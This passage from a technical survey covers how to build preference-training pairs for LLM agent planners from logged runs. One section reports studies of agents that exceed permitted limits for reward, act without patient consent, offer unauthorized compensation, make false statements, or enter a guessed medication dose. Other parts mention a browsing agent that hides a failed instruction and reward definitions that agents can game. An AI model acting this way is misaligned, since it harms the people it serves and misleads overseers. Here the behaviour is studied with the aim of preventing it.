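A plan's quality also depends on how the executor receives it. Xiong and colleagues normally put the plan in the task instruction. When they put it in the agent's thoughts instead, an 8-billion-parameter Llama executor's score on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks fell from 52.2 to 34.3, and a fine-tuned version's score fell from 81.3 to 25.4.

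A plan's wording can also affect whether the run succeeds. In one of their examples, the task was to put two pillows on a sofa, and the bad plan started with "go to sofa" and "go to sidetable". The game rejected both commands because it requires numbered names such as "sofa 1", and the executor kept retrying them. The instruction in the better plan was to go where the first pillow may be located, and the executor listed the numbered places and started with armchair 1, where both pillows were. The bad plan was also wrong about where the pillows were, but much of the failure came from the executor copying the plan's words too literally, when a stronger executor might have typed "sofa 1".

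An executor that often ignores its plan, like Oota and colleagues' ReAct executors, makes good and bad plans look more alike. Suppose an executor follows its plan in a third of runs and succeeds in 45% of the other runs, whatever the plan says. Measured quality is then 60% for a plan that works 90% of the time when followed and 40% for one that works 30% of the time when followed, so the 60-point difference between them shrinks to 20 points.

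### How often the label is wrong

Suppose those two plans, with success rates of 60% and 40%, get one run each. The better plan alone succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the worse plan alone with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The other 48% of comparisons are ties and produce no pair. Of the untied comparisons, 0.16 / 0.52, or 31%, pick the wrong plan. More runs help, but slowly:

| Runs per plan | Ties | Wrong plan chosen, among untied comparisons |
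|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 31% |
| 5 | 20% | 21% |
| 10 | 12% | 14% |
| 25 | 4% | 6% |

Using an executor that follows plans more reliably can help more than repeating the runs. If the executor always followed the two plans, their success rates would be 90% and 30%, and comparing a single run of each would favor the worse plan in only 4.5% of untied comparisons.

Repetition also uses up runs that could go to other tasks. Using ten runs on one pair of plans, with five runs per plan, yields on average 0.63 correct labels and 0.17 wrong ones. Using them on five pairs, with one run per plan, yields 1.8 correct labels and 0.8 wrong ones. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, so the net push toward better plans depends on the number of correct labels minus the number of wrong ones. That difference is 0.47 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so a developer with plenty of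 tasks should spread the runs out. With only a few hundred tasks, there may not be enough other tasks to use the runs on, and the planner can memorize each wrong label over several passes, so repeating runs is better.

### Meta Plan Optimization

*MPO* (Meta Plan Optimization) scores each plan by its average reward over repeated runs. After SFT, the planner writes five plans for each training task, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama executor attempts the task five times with each plan. The highest-scoring plan becomes the chosen output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output. Xiong and colleagues skip the task if all five plans score the same. They list 4,804 training tasks across ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, so 25 runs per task means about 120,000 runs for at most 4,804 pairs.

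Choosing the plans with the best and worst scores favors plans that got lucky or unlucky. Suppose each of five plans for an ALFWorld task has a 50% chance of success on any run. With five runs per plan, the best score averages 75% and the worst 25%. All five plans tie in fewer than 1% of such tasks, so nearly every task would produce a preference pair from two equally good plans.

Even when two plans differ, their scores exaggerate the difference. If true success rates follow a Beta(5,5) distribution (mean 50%, standard deviation 15 points), the expected true rate is 60% for a plan that succeeded in four of five runs and 40% for one that succeeded in one of five. A developer can check a selected pair by running both plans five more times and keeping the pair only if the same plan scores higher again. This takes ten extra runs and would remove 62% of the pairs in which both plans have a true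 success rate of 50%.

Despite this noise, the trained planner improved. Xiong and colleagues compared it with one planner trained only by SFT and another trained by RFT. RFT usually stands for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples outputs, keeps the good ones and trains the model to imitate them. The scores below are for unfamiliar tasks, with each planner guiding three different executors.

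| Executor and test set | No plan | SFT planner | RFT planner | MPO planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ScienceWorld | 56.0 | 59.5 | 61.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, ALFWorld | 83.6 | 91.0 | 89.6 | 93.3 |
| Llama 8B, ScienceWorld | 42.2 | 45.6 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
| Llama 8B, ALFWorld | 28.4 | 43.3 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 7B, ScienceWorld | 38.8 | 37.4 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
| Qwen 7B, ALFWorld | 75.4 | 73.9 | 78.3 | 82.8 |

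(The text of the paper gives GPT-4o's gain on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks as 11.1 points, but its tables give 9.7.)

The comparison with RFT is the closest test of whether rejected plans add anything, and MPO scores higher in all six rows, by 1.8 to 6.0 points. On ALFWorld, these leads amount to five or six tasks out of 134, which is too few to be conclusive in any single row. The rows also aren't independent, because all three executors used the same set of test plans. The evidence favors training on preferred and rejected plans together, but it doesn't show precisely how large the benefit is.

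SFT's share of the total gain varies. SFT plans accounted for 14.9 of the 23.8 points Llama gained on ALFWorld, but only 3.5 of the 11.8 points GPT-4o gained on ScienceWorld. For Qwen, they lowered both scores.

All the labels came from Llama's runs, but the plans also helped GPT-4o and Qwen. Among Qwen executors, the benefit grew with model size and then shrank. The plans hurt the 3-billion-parameter executor, so a developer using one that small should score plans with their own executor or run it without plans.

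### Was it the plan?

MPO can restart a game any number of times, and each run has only one plan. A stored failed run from a larger system may contain several plans and the work of several components, any of which could have caused the failure.

Having a language model read the run's log takes the fewest resources. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate judges for the quality of the plan, whether the agent followed it, and whether the result met the user's goal. This helps with labeling, since a failed run is much stronger evidence against a plan that the agent followed than against one it ignored. But the plan-quality judge was the least consistent when scoring the same logs repeatedly. Its Krippendorff's alpha across repeated scorings was 0.63 (1 is perfect agreement), and rose to 0.81 after an automated search for a better prompt.

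People also find it hard to assign blame from logs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 failed runs in which earlier annotators had marked a single step as the cause of the failure. They considered the marking uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the system had made several attempts with different plans, each with its own mistake. In five, the agents had failed to coordinate. In one run, the orchestrator, which does the planning, told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem.

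DoVer tests a suspected cause of failure by changing the run. A language model splits the log into trials, each starting with a plan and ending when the system plans again. For each trial, the model predicts which step went wrong and writes a correction, either to the plan or to an instruction the orchestrator gave another agent. The system then runs three times from the state saved just before that step, with the correction in place. If at least two of the three runs succeed, Ma and colleagues count the prediction as validated. If the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs but the system still fails with little progress, they count it as refuted.

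On the easiest of three question sets, this validated 35% of the guesses, partly validated 13%, and refuted 24%, while 29% were inconclusive. On the two harder sets, 58% and 67% were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the correction. In one case, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, where the needed link was, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. Judging the instruction by the run's outcome would have marked it as bad, even though the problem was that the agent lacked a tool. After Ma and colleagues added a scroll-to-bottom tool and fixed the handling of PDFs, corrections to the orchestrator's messages solved this case and two others.

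A validated correction to a plan is useful for DPO because the original and corrected plans are both responses to the same history. However, DoVer compares the corrected runs with the single original failure. If the original plan would succeed in 40% of replays, three replays without any correction would produce at least two successes 35% of the time. Before training on such pairs, a developer should replay the original plan as often as the corrected one.

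*Online Joint Fine-Tuning of Multi-Agent Flows* (Mineiro, 2024) uses a similar kind of replay for training. The system first completes a task normally. At each point where a component produced an output, the method generates an alternative, substitutes it and runs the system to the end. Whichever of the two outputs led to the better result becomes the preferred one for that component. The components then train on these pairs with an online version of DPO, which updates them after each small batch of runs.

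Everything before the changed output stays fixed, so both outputs have the same prompt. Comparing single runs is still noisy, and Mineiro needed more than one alternative run to get the best results. The number of extra calls grows with the square of the run's length. With one alternative at each point, a run of 10 component calls needs 55 extra calls, and a run of 50 needs 1,275. A developer who trains only the planner can avoid many of these calls by changing only the planner's outputs. If each run has a single plan, made at the start, the method then reduces to comparing complete runs of two plans, much as MPO does.

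Mineiro tested the method on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The system writes a search query, retrieves a document, decides whether to search again and then answers. On the development set, its score for finding the right documents rose from 0.44 to 0.89. The answer score rose from 0.07 to 0.63, but the component that writes the final short answer trained directly on correct answers, so that gain doesn't isolate the effect of preferences. Mineiro calls the results preliminary and expects trouble with runs of around 50 calls, where changing one output may rarely turn a failure into a success. The method also needs to return the environment to an earlier state and try something else, which isn't possible with real customers on a website.

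### Labels from a verifier

If a program can check a plan directly, the developer can label plans without running them. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots and simulated cars. Its planner, GPT-4.1 mini, writes each plan as a short program that calls functions such as "stop" or "publish velocity". A model checker, which examines every possible path through a program, can determine whether the plan complies with rules that experts have translated into formal logic. RepV extends this to rules written in ordinary language.

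RepV first uses a language model to predict whether a plan complies with a rule and to generate an explanation. A small network, trained on 400 plans labeled by the model checker, then estimates whether that prediction is right. If the language model predicts a violation and the network classifies that prediction as wrong, RepV labels the plan compliant. RepV was at least 95% accurate on driving tasks like those in training and at least 90% accurate on tasks for an indoor robot and a drone.

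Yang and colleagues call a plan "safe" when the language model's prediction matches the model checker's result, even if both results are that the plan breaks the rule. RepV's "probabilistic guarantee" likewise measures confidence in the verdict, so a plan that clearly violates a rule can have a high guarantee. To form DPO pairs, Yang and colleagues sampled two plans per task and preferred the one with the higher guarantee *of compliance*. Ranking plans by the raw guarantee could favor plans that break the rule.

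They trained the planner on 200 such pairs, and it complied with the rules more often than planners trained by SFT on unfiltered plans or on plans chosen by the language model's own confidence. They report an improvement of 10 to 20 points from their two methods, DPO and SFT on plans with high guarantees.

RepV doesn't check whether the plan completes the task. For example, one of its rules forbids the car from issuing a movement command right after it observes a pedestrian, and a plan that never moves the car satisfies this rule. Ranking by confidence also creates a preference between two compliant plans, and that preference may reflect only how closely each resembles plans the verifier already handles well.

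Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Personal Requirements Become Supervision for Planning?*, built a much broader verifier for Noura, a system that plans a week of meals for people with several chronic conditions. The verifier applies rules from five clinical guidelines and the labels of 20 drug products. It also limits repetition and requires the plan to keep some of the person's usual foods. After a solver adjusts the portions, the verifier checks the whole week and lists each violation.

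For DPO, Noura compares two revisions of the same meals on the same day, each inserted into the same weekly plan. The chosen revision must reduce the number of violations without adding new ones. The rejected revision adds violations or leaves them unchanged. Noura checks the whole week because a change can fix one day and break a limit elsewhere. For example, if a food is allowed on four days and already appears on three, adding it to one more day may be fine, but adding it to two would exceed the limit.

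Wu and colleagues tested the resulting planner, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, on health records from 4,993 people:

| Planner | Plans passing every check | Failed rule checks | Healthy Eating Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0% | 1,587 | 80.0 |
| After SFT on its own plans | 41.0% | 641 | 77.4 |
| After DPO on its own revisions | 50.6% | 547 | 75.2 |

The labels did not use the Healthy Eating Index, which scores diets against general dietary guidelines, and the index fell as the pass rate rose. In a separate test with 300 people, further training with RL lowered it from 74.0 to 68.9, while the share of energy from familiar foods or close substitutes rose from 63.0% to 75.4%. The planner seems to have passed the checks partly by staying closer to what people already ate.

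A higher pass rate doesn't have to lower the index. SFT on plans from both this model and the stronger GPT-6 Luna gave a pass rate of 72.5% and an index of 83.4. The index played no part in those training examples either, but Wu and colleagues did require this planner to meet a minimum index score before the large test. The index doesn't measure clinical suitability, and a diet that is healthy for a particular patient may score lower than a typical one. The verifier also can't check when a patient takes a medication or whether laboratory monitoring takes place, and it lets a plan pass when missing data leave a rule unresolved.

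### Success by an unwanted route

Success labels ignore how the agent reached the result, which is the opposite of RepV's weakness. An agent that completes a task by deleting someone else's files gets the same label as one that completes it properly, so DPO can train the planner to prefer the plan that led to the deletion.

On tasks with procedural rules, agents often reach the right outcome while breaking a rule. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921, most often by acting without a required permission, usually the patient's consent. The share of successful runs that broke a rule rose from 11% on light tasks to 45% on hard ones. A developer who collects successful runs from hard tasks may therefore collect many that broke rules.

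Automated checks of the steps in a run also make mistakes, and not every violation is serious. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 airline customer-service runs by GPT-5 that had earned full reward but had been flagged by a language-model judge. It confirmed violations in 30 of them, including offers of unauthorized compensation and false statements about cancellation rules. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 128 of 140 Claude traces contained a message that combined text for the user with a tool call. The system's instructions prohibited this, but it may harm nobody.

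Reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes can teach a model to break rules. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks in which an agent may use an outside service up to a stated limit, but can do more real work by exceeding it. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward only for the work done. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks had this conflict, the model exceeded the limit for extra reward in 97.9% of attempts on one such task after only 128 updates. Shen designed the tasks so that exceeding the limit always earns more reward than any permitted strategy, so the figure doesn't measure how often such conflicts occur in ordinary work.

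A model can keep breaking rules even when it gains nothing by doing so. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) used rules that don't affect whether the task succeeds, such as reading a file before changing it. Models trained only on outcomes learned to do the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. On a set of command-line tasks, adding a penalty for each harmful action cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the variation between training runs. Training with the penalty alone reduced success to zero in every run, because a model can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing. A planner trained only on RepV's labels could also learn to do nothing.

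Shen subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any run that breaks a rule. The best permitted strategy beats the best prohibited one only if $\lambda$ is larger than the difference between their rewards. The model trained with $\lambda = 1$ completed 89.1% of 32 unfamiliar tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained only on task reward.

The same correction works for plan labels. Suppose one plan succeeds in 90% of runs but breaks a rule in 50%, while another succeeds in 60% and never breaks one. Without a penalty, the first plan scores higher. With $\lambda = 1$, the first plan scores 0.4 and the second 0.6. The executor may be what causes a violation, but averaging over several runs at least shows how often a plan leads to one.

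*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for DPO. Plaut ran 27 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, and language-model judges separately scored each run's helpfulness and safety from 0 to 3. One task asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. One model guessed 1,500 mg twice a day, entered it in the patient's record, and scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After DPO on safety, the same model asked for the dose instead and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, but this run would rank below the guess if runs were labeled only by whether they completed the request.

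Plaut then trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO on whole traces, ranked by helpfulness, safety or the average of the two. Across all the trained models, gains in one score correlated with losses in the other ($R^2 = 0.77$). The labels don't explain this, because the two scores were almost uncorrelated in the training data ($R^2 = 0.01$). A model trained first on safety and then on helpfulness kept 84% of its safety advantage over a model trained only on helpfulness, but in the reverse order almost none of the helpfulness advantage remained. A developer could therefore train on safety first and on success labels second, although Plaut warns that the helpfulness training may have been weak.

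Training on the average of the safety and helpfulness scores didn't produce models that were both safe and helpful, possibly because of how Plaut selected the pairs. Plaut kept a pair only if the averages differed by at least 2 points. A fully safe and helpful run averages 3, while a run that completes the task unsafely, with 3 for helpfulness and 0 or 1 for safety, averages 1.5 or 2. The filter therefore removed every pair that contrasted a safe success with an unsafe one. To teach a planner that difference, a developer has to set separate conditions for success and for violations, and include pairs in which both runs succeed but only the rejected one breaks a rule.

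## Pairing successful and failed runs

After judging the plans in a log, a developer still has to pair them for DPO. Both plans in a pair must answer the same prompt, which for a dynamic planner includes the run so far. Logged runs rarely share a prompt in this way. Suppose a developer pairs a successful plan for looking at a CD with a failed plan for looking at a bowl. DPO then makes the CD plan more likely after its prompt and the bowl plan less likely after its own, although the bowl plan may have been the best one available. The label on such a pair mostly reflects which task was easier. Suppose easy tasks succeed in 90% of runs and hard ones in 30%, whatever the plan. When an easy run is paired with a hard one and only one of them succeeds, it is the easy one 95% of the time.

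Two runs can have the same task but different states. "Open drawer 3" is a good step if the drawer contains the CD, but a wasted one if the CD is on a shelf. Runs can also reach the same state through different histories. For example, two agents may stand at the same desk holding the CD, one after three steps and the other after searching ten drawers. Both need the same next step, but the planner would receive different input text in each case.

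A developer can avoid this problem by choosing how much of each run to compare. Most methods for this train a single model to both plan and act, but they also apply to a dynamic planner if a "step" means whatever the planner writes at that point. With a static planner, the developer can compare only whole plans, as in MPO.

### Whole traces

*Trial and Error* introduced exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO) in 2024, and later work followed its way of pairing runs. ETO starts with SFT on expert runs. The fine-tuned agent then attempts each training task once, and ETO pairs its run with the expert's run on the same task. The run with the higher reward becomes the chosen output, and ETO drops the pair if the rewards are equal. The prompt is just the task, which both runs share, and the output is everything the agent writes afterward.

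This gives at most one pair per task in each round, or 1,938 for WebShop, 1,483 for ScienceWorld and 3,321 for ALFWorld. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 agent, ETO raised the score on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks from 53.0 to 65.0 and on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 67.2 to 72.4. Adding the agent's own successful runs to the SFT data instead gave only 54.3 and 66.4, so the failed runs seem to have helped in a way that more successful runs did not. But a second round on ALFWorld left the agent below its SFT score, probably because every round reuses the same tasks and expert traces.

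ETO assumes that the agent went wrong from its first action, which *Trial and Error* lists as a limitation and later methods try to fix.

### Branches of a search tree

An agent that backtracks and tries a different action produces several outputs for one prompt. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes its pairs from ToolBench, a collection of more than 120,000 traces in which ChatGPT answered requests by calling real web services. When a series of calls failed, ChatGPT returned to an earlier point and tried a different call. Each trace is therefore a tree, with one path that reached an answer and often several abandoned ones. Wherever the tree branches along the successful path, the paper pairs the call on that path with a sibling call that ChatGPT abandoned.

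The sibling calls originally had slightly different prompts. On each attempt after the first, ToolBench showed ChatGPT its earlier calls and asked for a different one. The search stops when it finds an answer, so the successful call is always the last sibling, and its prompt had the most of these hints. Chen and colleagues removed the hints before training.

Training used 8,202 of the 69,393 preference pairs. The pass rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose from 0.53 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.65, and the average search shrank from 32.1 steps to 22.6. However, a run passes if it ends with any answer that isn't an apology, even an incorrect one. The model's win rate, based on ChatGPT comparing the model's solutions with its own, rose less, from 0.61 to 0.65. Some of the increase in pass rate may therefore come from the model giving up less often.

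A failed run is also weak evidence against the sibling call that led to it, because ChatGPT may have made its mistake several calls later. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by running many attempts through each branch. Its agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which proposes several actions on each web page, follows promising ones to the end of the task, and scores each action by the average outcome of the runs that passed through it. The final score combines this average with the base model's own ranking of the actions. Two actions on the same page become a pair if their final scores differ by more than a threshold.

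They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that made restaurant reservations on OpenTable:

| Training | Successful reservations |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| SFT on 600 of its own successful runs | 67.2% |
| Then DPO on whole traces | 71.8% |
| Or DPO on branches, scored by outcome only | 75.2% |
| Or DPO on branches, scored by outcome and ranking | 81.7% |

Branch pairs beat whole traces by 9.9 points, but only 3.4 of those came from changing the unit of comparison. The other 6.5 came from the model's rankings. On WebShop, branch pairs beat whole traces by just 0.9 points. Putta and colleagues attribute the difference to length, since an OpenTable task takes 13.9 steps on average and a WebShop task 6.8. (The whole-trace WebShop score is itself uncertain, because their text gives 40.6% and a figure caption 37.5%.)

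This agent writes its overall plan as part of its first action, so only the pairs at the root of the tree compare plans. The search also has to return to earlier states, as Mineiro's method does. On a site that takes payments or sends messages, a failed branch can do real damage.

### Single steps scored by further runs

*Trial and Error* also tried comparing single steps. The agent followed the expert's trace up to some point, chose its own next action and continued to the end. The action was judged good or bad by the result of that one run. Training on these pairs gave a WebShop score of 8.3, compared with 63.1 after SFT alone. A lower learning rate and a higher $\beta$ raised the score only to 62.8.

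The labels probably caused the problem. Suppose the agent's action and the expert's are equally good, so that the agent would go on to succeed 60% of the time after either one. The expert's run is always a success because the developer kept only successful ones. The agent's action becomes a rejected output whenever its single run fails, which happens 40% of the time.

A few months later, *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) made step pairs work by scoring both actions the same way. In its method, IPR, the SFT agent finishes the task five times after the expert's action and five times after its own, and each action's score is the average reward of its five runs. On ALFWorld, the agent's action becomes a rejected output only if it scores more than 0.5 below the expert's and its original run also ended with a lower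 reward. For the two equally good actions above, the agent's action is rejected about 2% of the time instead of 40%.

In IPR, the rejected output contains the agent's action and everything the agent did afterward, and the chosen output contains the rest of the expert's trace. The comparison starts at the right place, but it also includes the later steps, so the effects of length described earlier still apply.

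IPR averaged 69.4 across four test sets with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 agent, compared with 66.4 for ETO and 60.6 for SFT. Its loss combines step pairs with ETO's whole-trace pairs and an SFT term. Removing the step pairs lowered the WebShop score from 71.3 to 66.4, while removing the whole-trace pairs lowered it only to 70.2. Removing the SFT term lowered the scores most, to 61.8 on WebShop and from 61.3 to 31.7 on a database-query benchmark.

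Xiong and colleagues checked the WebShop labels against a hand-written scoring rule and found that up to 82% of pairs were in the right order. That check covered only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.35. The training data included any pair with a gap above 0.01, so its labels were probably less accurate.

IPR looks for mistakes at steps along the expert's path, which the agent may not often reach. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) instead starts from the agent's own failed runs. It looks for steps where a different action turns the failure into a success, and trains only on pairs from those steps.

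### Groups of steps

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, explain the problems with comparing whole traces and with comparing single steps. The outcome of a whole trace is a stable signal, but it doesn't show which of thirty steps mattered. A comparison of single steps points to a specific decision, but its label is noisy because it rests on a handful of further runs. Some behavior also has no value until it is complete. To get an apple from the fridge, an agent has to go to the fridge, open it and take the apple, and none of these steps is worth much alone.

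Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL) adds a unit between the whole run and the single step. GPT-4o divides each expert trace into subtasks, such as finding an object or operating an appliance. At the start of each subtask, the SFT model writes its own sequence with the same number of steps. Five further runs from the end of each sequence determine its score. Training begins with pairs of short sequences whose scores are far apart, then adds longer sequences and pairs with closer scores.

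Gao and colleagues compared the methods on the same two Qwen2.5 models. The scores are averages over three benchmarks, and the last column gives the number of model calls needed to build the ALFWorld pairs with the smaller model.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.0 | 60.9 | 0 |
| ETO (whole traces) | 55.4 | 63.5 | 30,000 |
| IPR (steps) | 55.5 | 63.8 | 750,000 |
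| HPL (groups) | 59.4 | 67.3 | 221,000 |

IPR beat ETO by 3.0 points in Xiong and colleagues' own tests, but here it leads by less than half a point with either Qwen model and takes 25 times as many calls. HPL does better than both, but its row leaves out some of the calls it needs. The HPL loss includes whole-trace and step pairs as well as groups, and building all of them would take about a million calls.

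GPT-4o isn't essential for dividing the traces. Cutting them into groups of three steps gave 66.3 with the 7-billion-parameter model, though only 56.7 with the smaller model. The order of training also matters. In a separate comparison with the larger model, mixing all the groups from the start lowered the average by 2.5 points, most of HPL's lead over IPR.

Gao and colleagues also prove that groups reduce variance while adding little bias, but the proof doesn't cover these tasks because it requires groups shorter than the trace. With their $\beta$ of 0.3, a maximum reward of 1, an allowed bias of 0.1 and a discount of 10% per step, their formula gives groups of 39 steps, but their ALFWorld runs stop at 30. A simpler explanation is that a badly done subtask lowers the chance of success more than one bad step does, so the drop is more likely to show up in five runs.

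### Divergence points in stored runs

All the step and group methods so far restart the environment to collect more runs. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) builds pairs from existing traces. Its agent, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, helps simulated customers of an airline, a shop, a phone company and a bank in the tau2-bench benchmark. A controller called ToolGraph adds advice about the order of tool calls to the agent's prompt and picks the best of up to three candidate calls.

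The method first scans the traces for low-reward runs and gives each a symptom:

- a redundant read, in which the agent retrieves data it already has
- a progress stall, meaning three or more turns in a row that only read data, after the first 30% of the steps
- a tool execution error
- running out of the 50 steps allowed
- a strategy error, which covers any run with a reward of 0.5 or less and none of the other symptoms

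The scan records the step where the symptom occurred. Tang keeps at most the two most severe cases per task, so a task that fails constantly can't fill the dataset.

For each case, the method looks for a successful run of the same task that passed through a similar state. It summarizes a state by the customer record or booking involved, the fields the agent knows, the last tool, the last type of action and the type of goal still pending. Two states are compatible if they share the record and the pending goal, and if the Jaccard overlap of their known fields (the number known in both runs divided by the number known in either) is at least 40%. The method picks the compatible state from a successful run with the greatest overlap. If the two runs took different actions there, that is the divergence point.

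The pair's prompt consists of the system instructions, ToolGraph's advice and the *successful* run up to the point where the two runs diverge. The successful run's next action is the chosen output, and the failed run's action is the rejected one.

Both outputs now have the same prompt, but the rejected action originally followed a different history, so its label may be wrong in the new context. Suppose the failed run's history contains the customer's ID, booking, fare class and payment method, while the successful run's history contains only the ID and booking. They share two of the four fields, or 50%, which is enough for a match. If the failed run then looks up the payment method again, the call is redundant. After the successful run's history, the same call would be the first lookup and possibly useful, but DPO would still make it less likely there.

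If no state matches, the method compares the two traces message by message from the start, using each message's role and first 50 characters, and treats the first difference as the divergence point. If that difference is in the customer's message, the prompt uses the successful run's version, so the rejected action was again a reply to a different message from the one in the prompt.

Tau2-bench marks which of an agent's actions were correct, and Tang uses these marks to discard a pair if the successful run had already made an error before the divergence point, or if the rejected action was in fact correct. This filter removed 57% of the candidate pairs for the shop and 26% for the airline, a rough indication of how many bad pairs unfiltered logs might produce. In the printed algorithm, the filter applies only to pairs from the message-by-message comparison. The method also drops pairs whose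 actions are nearly identical and keeps at most five per task. That left 161 pairs for training and validation.

| | No controller | ToolGraph | ToolGraph and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.713 |
| Shop (114 tasks) | 0.219 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
| Bank (97 tasks) | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.072 |
| All 375 tasks | 0.304 | 0.338 | 0.355 |

DPO added 0.017 to the average reward, half as much as ToolGraph added. The gains were concentrated in the airline and shop tasks, where 40 tasks improved and 25 got worse. If DPO had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The training pairs came from the same tasks used for testing, and Tang chose the best of 16 training configurations by its score on those tasks, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

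The score on the phone company tasks hardly changed. In about half of these runs, the agent used all 50 steps looking up phone lines and never took an action that changed anything, so the traces had no wrong action to compare. Tang suggests using example runs that show when to stop gathering information.

The prompt in each pair must also match the prompt the model is given after training. In an earlier version of the method, Tang trained the model without ToolGraph's advice in the prompt and then ran it with the advice. The average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296.

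*EvoCUA* (2026) applies a similar method to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. A vision-language model compares a failed run with a successful one to find the error, then searches nearby steps in the successful run for a matching screen. *EvoCUA* builds a correction pair at the error and a reflection pair at the screen that follows it. The reflection pair favors stopping to reconsider over continuing blindly, so the agent can also learn to recover.

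### The household runs as pairs

The two CD runs can supply a pair of each kind. Suppose a dynamic planner writes one step at a time, the executor carries out each step, and a run can last up to 30 steps.

| Unit | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | The task | Go to shelf 1, take the CD, go to desk 1, switch on the lamp | Go to shelf 1, go to desk 1, switch on the lamp, look at the CD 27 times |
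| Search branch | The task and the visit to shelf 1 | Take the CD | Take the bowl |
| Scored step | The task and the visit to shelf 1 | Take the CD, go to desk 1, switch on the lamp | Go to desk 1, switch on the lamp, look at the CD 27 times |
| Group | The task | Go to shelf 1, take the CD | Go to shelf 1, go to desk 1 |
| Divergence point | The task and the visit to shelf 1 | Take the CD | Go to desk 1 |

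The whole-trace pair favors taking the CD, but 27 of its 30 rejected steps are the same useless command, "look at the CD". The planner can lower the loss mainly by learning not to repeat that command, which would end the loop without completing the task. The scored-step pair has the same weakness because its rejected steps also run to the end of the trace.

In the search-branch pair, the agent had tried the bowl, reached a dead end and come back. Training on this pair teaches the planner to take the object named in the task, but not to take it *before* leaving for the lamp, because the agent never tried leaving without it during the search.

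The divergence-point pair isolates that lesson. After the CD comes into view, the better step is to pick it up and the worse one is to walk to the desk. The group pair includes the same contrast within the subtask of getting the CD. Both of its sequences begin with the visit to shelf 1, so that step's contribution cancels out of the margin. A reflection pair would start later, at the desk, with going back for the CD as the preferred step and switching on the lamp as the rejected one.

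### Twelve good steps and one bad one

In a longer failed run on the same task, the agent searches nine places, finds the CD in the tenth, takes it at step 11 and carries it to the desk lamp at step 12. At step 13, it puts the CD down on the desk. It then switches on the lamp and spends its remaining steps looking at the CD, which it is no longer holding.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that pairing whole runs teaches a model to avoid every action in the failed run, including the good ones. It reports that this lowers success by about 6.5%, a figure it takes from a method called TGPO. The warning is correct for most logs. But if the successful run begins with the same twelve steps and replies as the failed one, word for word, those steps cancel in the DPO loss, as any shared opening does.

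Real runs rarely match this closely. A successful run may search the room in a different order or word the same thoughts differently. The good steps then don't cancel, and DPO lowers the probability of all twelve in the failed run with the same weight as step 13. "Take the CD" becomes less likely after the failed run's history and more likely after the successful run's. The planner may still learn to take the CD in general, but the two updates work against each other.

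Pairing steps at search branches can also penalize a good step. Suppose the successful and failed paths split at the first step, and the agent made its mistake twelve steps later on the failed path. Chen and colleagues' method rejects the failed path's first step, and the eleven good steps in between don't appear in any pair. This error is less likely in Agent Q because other runs that took the same first step and succeeded would raise its score.

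IPR mostly avoids penalizing good steps. At steps 1 to 12, the agent's choices and the expert's would lead to similar scores, so few of these steps would pass the threshold. At step 13, putting the CD down would produce a pair only if the agent rarely picked it up again in its five further runs. If it usually recovered, IPR would not correct the mistake. A group pair is more likely to penalize good steps, because a group that starts at step 11 or 12 can include them along with the bad one.

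A divergence-point pair doesn't penalize any of the first twelve steps if the method finds step 13, but the symptom may appear later. In this run the symptom is the endless looking, which has no matching state in the successful run because that game ended when the lamp came on. Tang's method would then compare the traces from the beginning and might choose the first place where the two searches differed, even though both steps there are good. The correctness marks in tau2-bench could be used to catch this mistake, but ordinary logs don't have them.

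A developer without such marks can have another model look for the error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains a model to label each step of a run as correct or incorrect. On failed runs, the main part of the model's reward is the product of two scores, one for labeling correct steps as correct and one for catching mistakes, so a model that marked all thirty steps as wrong would get zero for this part. If the environment can be restarted, the developer could test the diagnosis with a replay like DoVer's before any training.

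### Expert successes and the model's own

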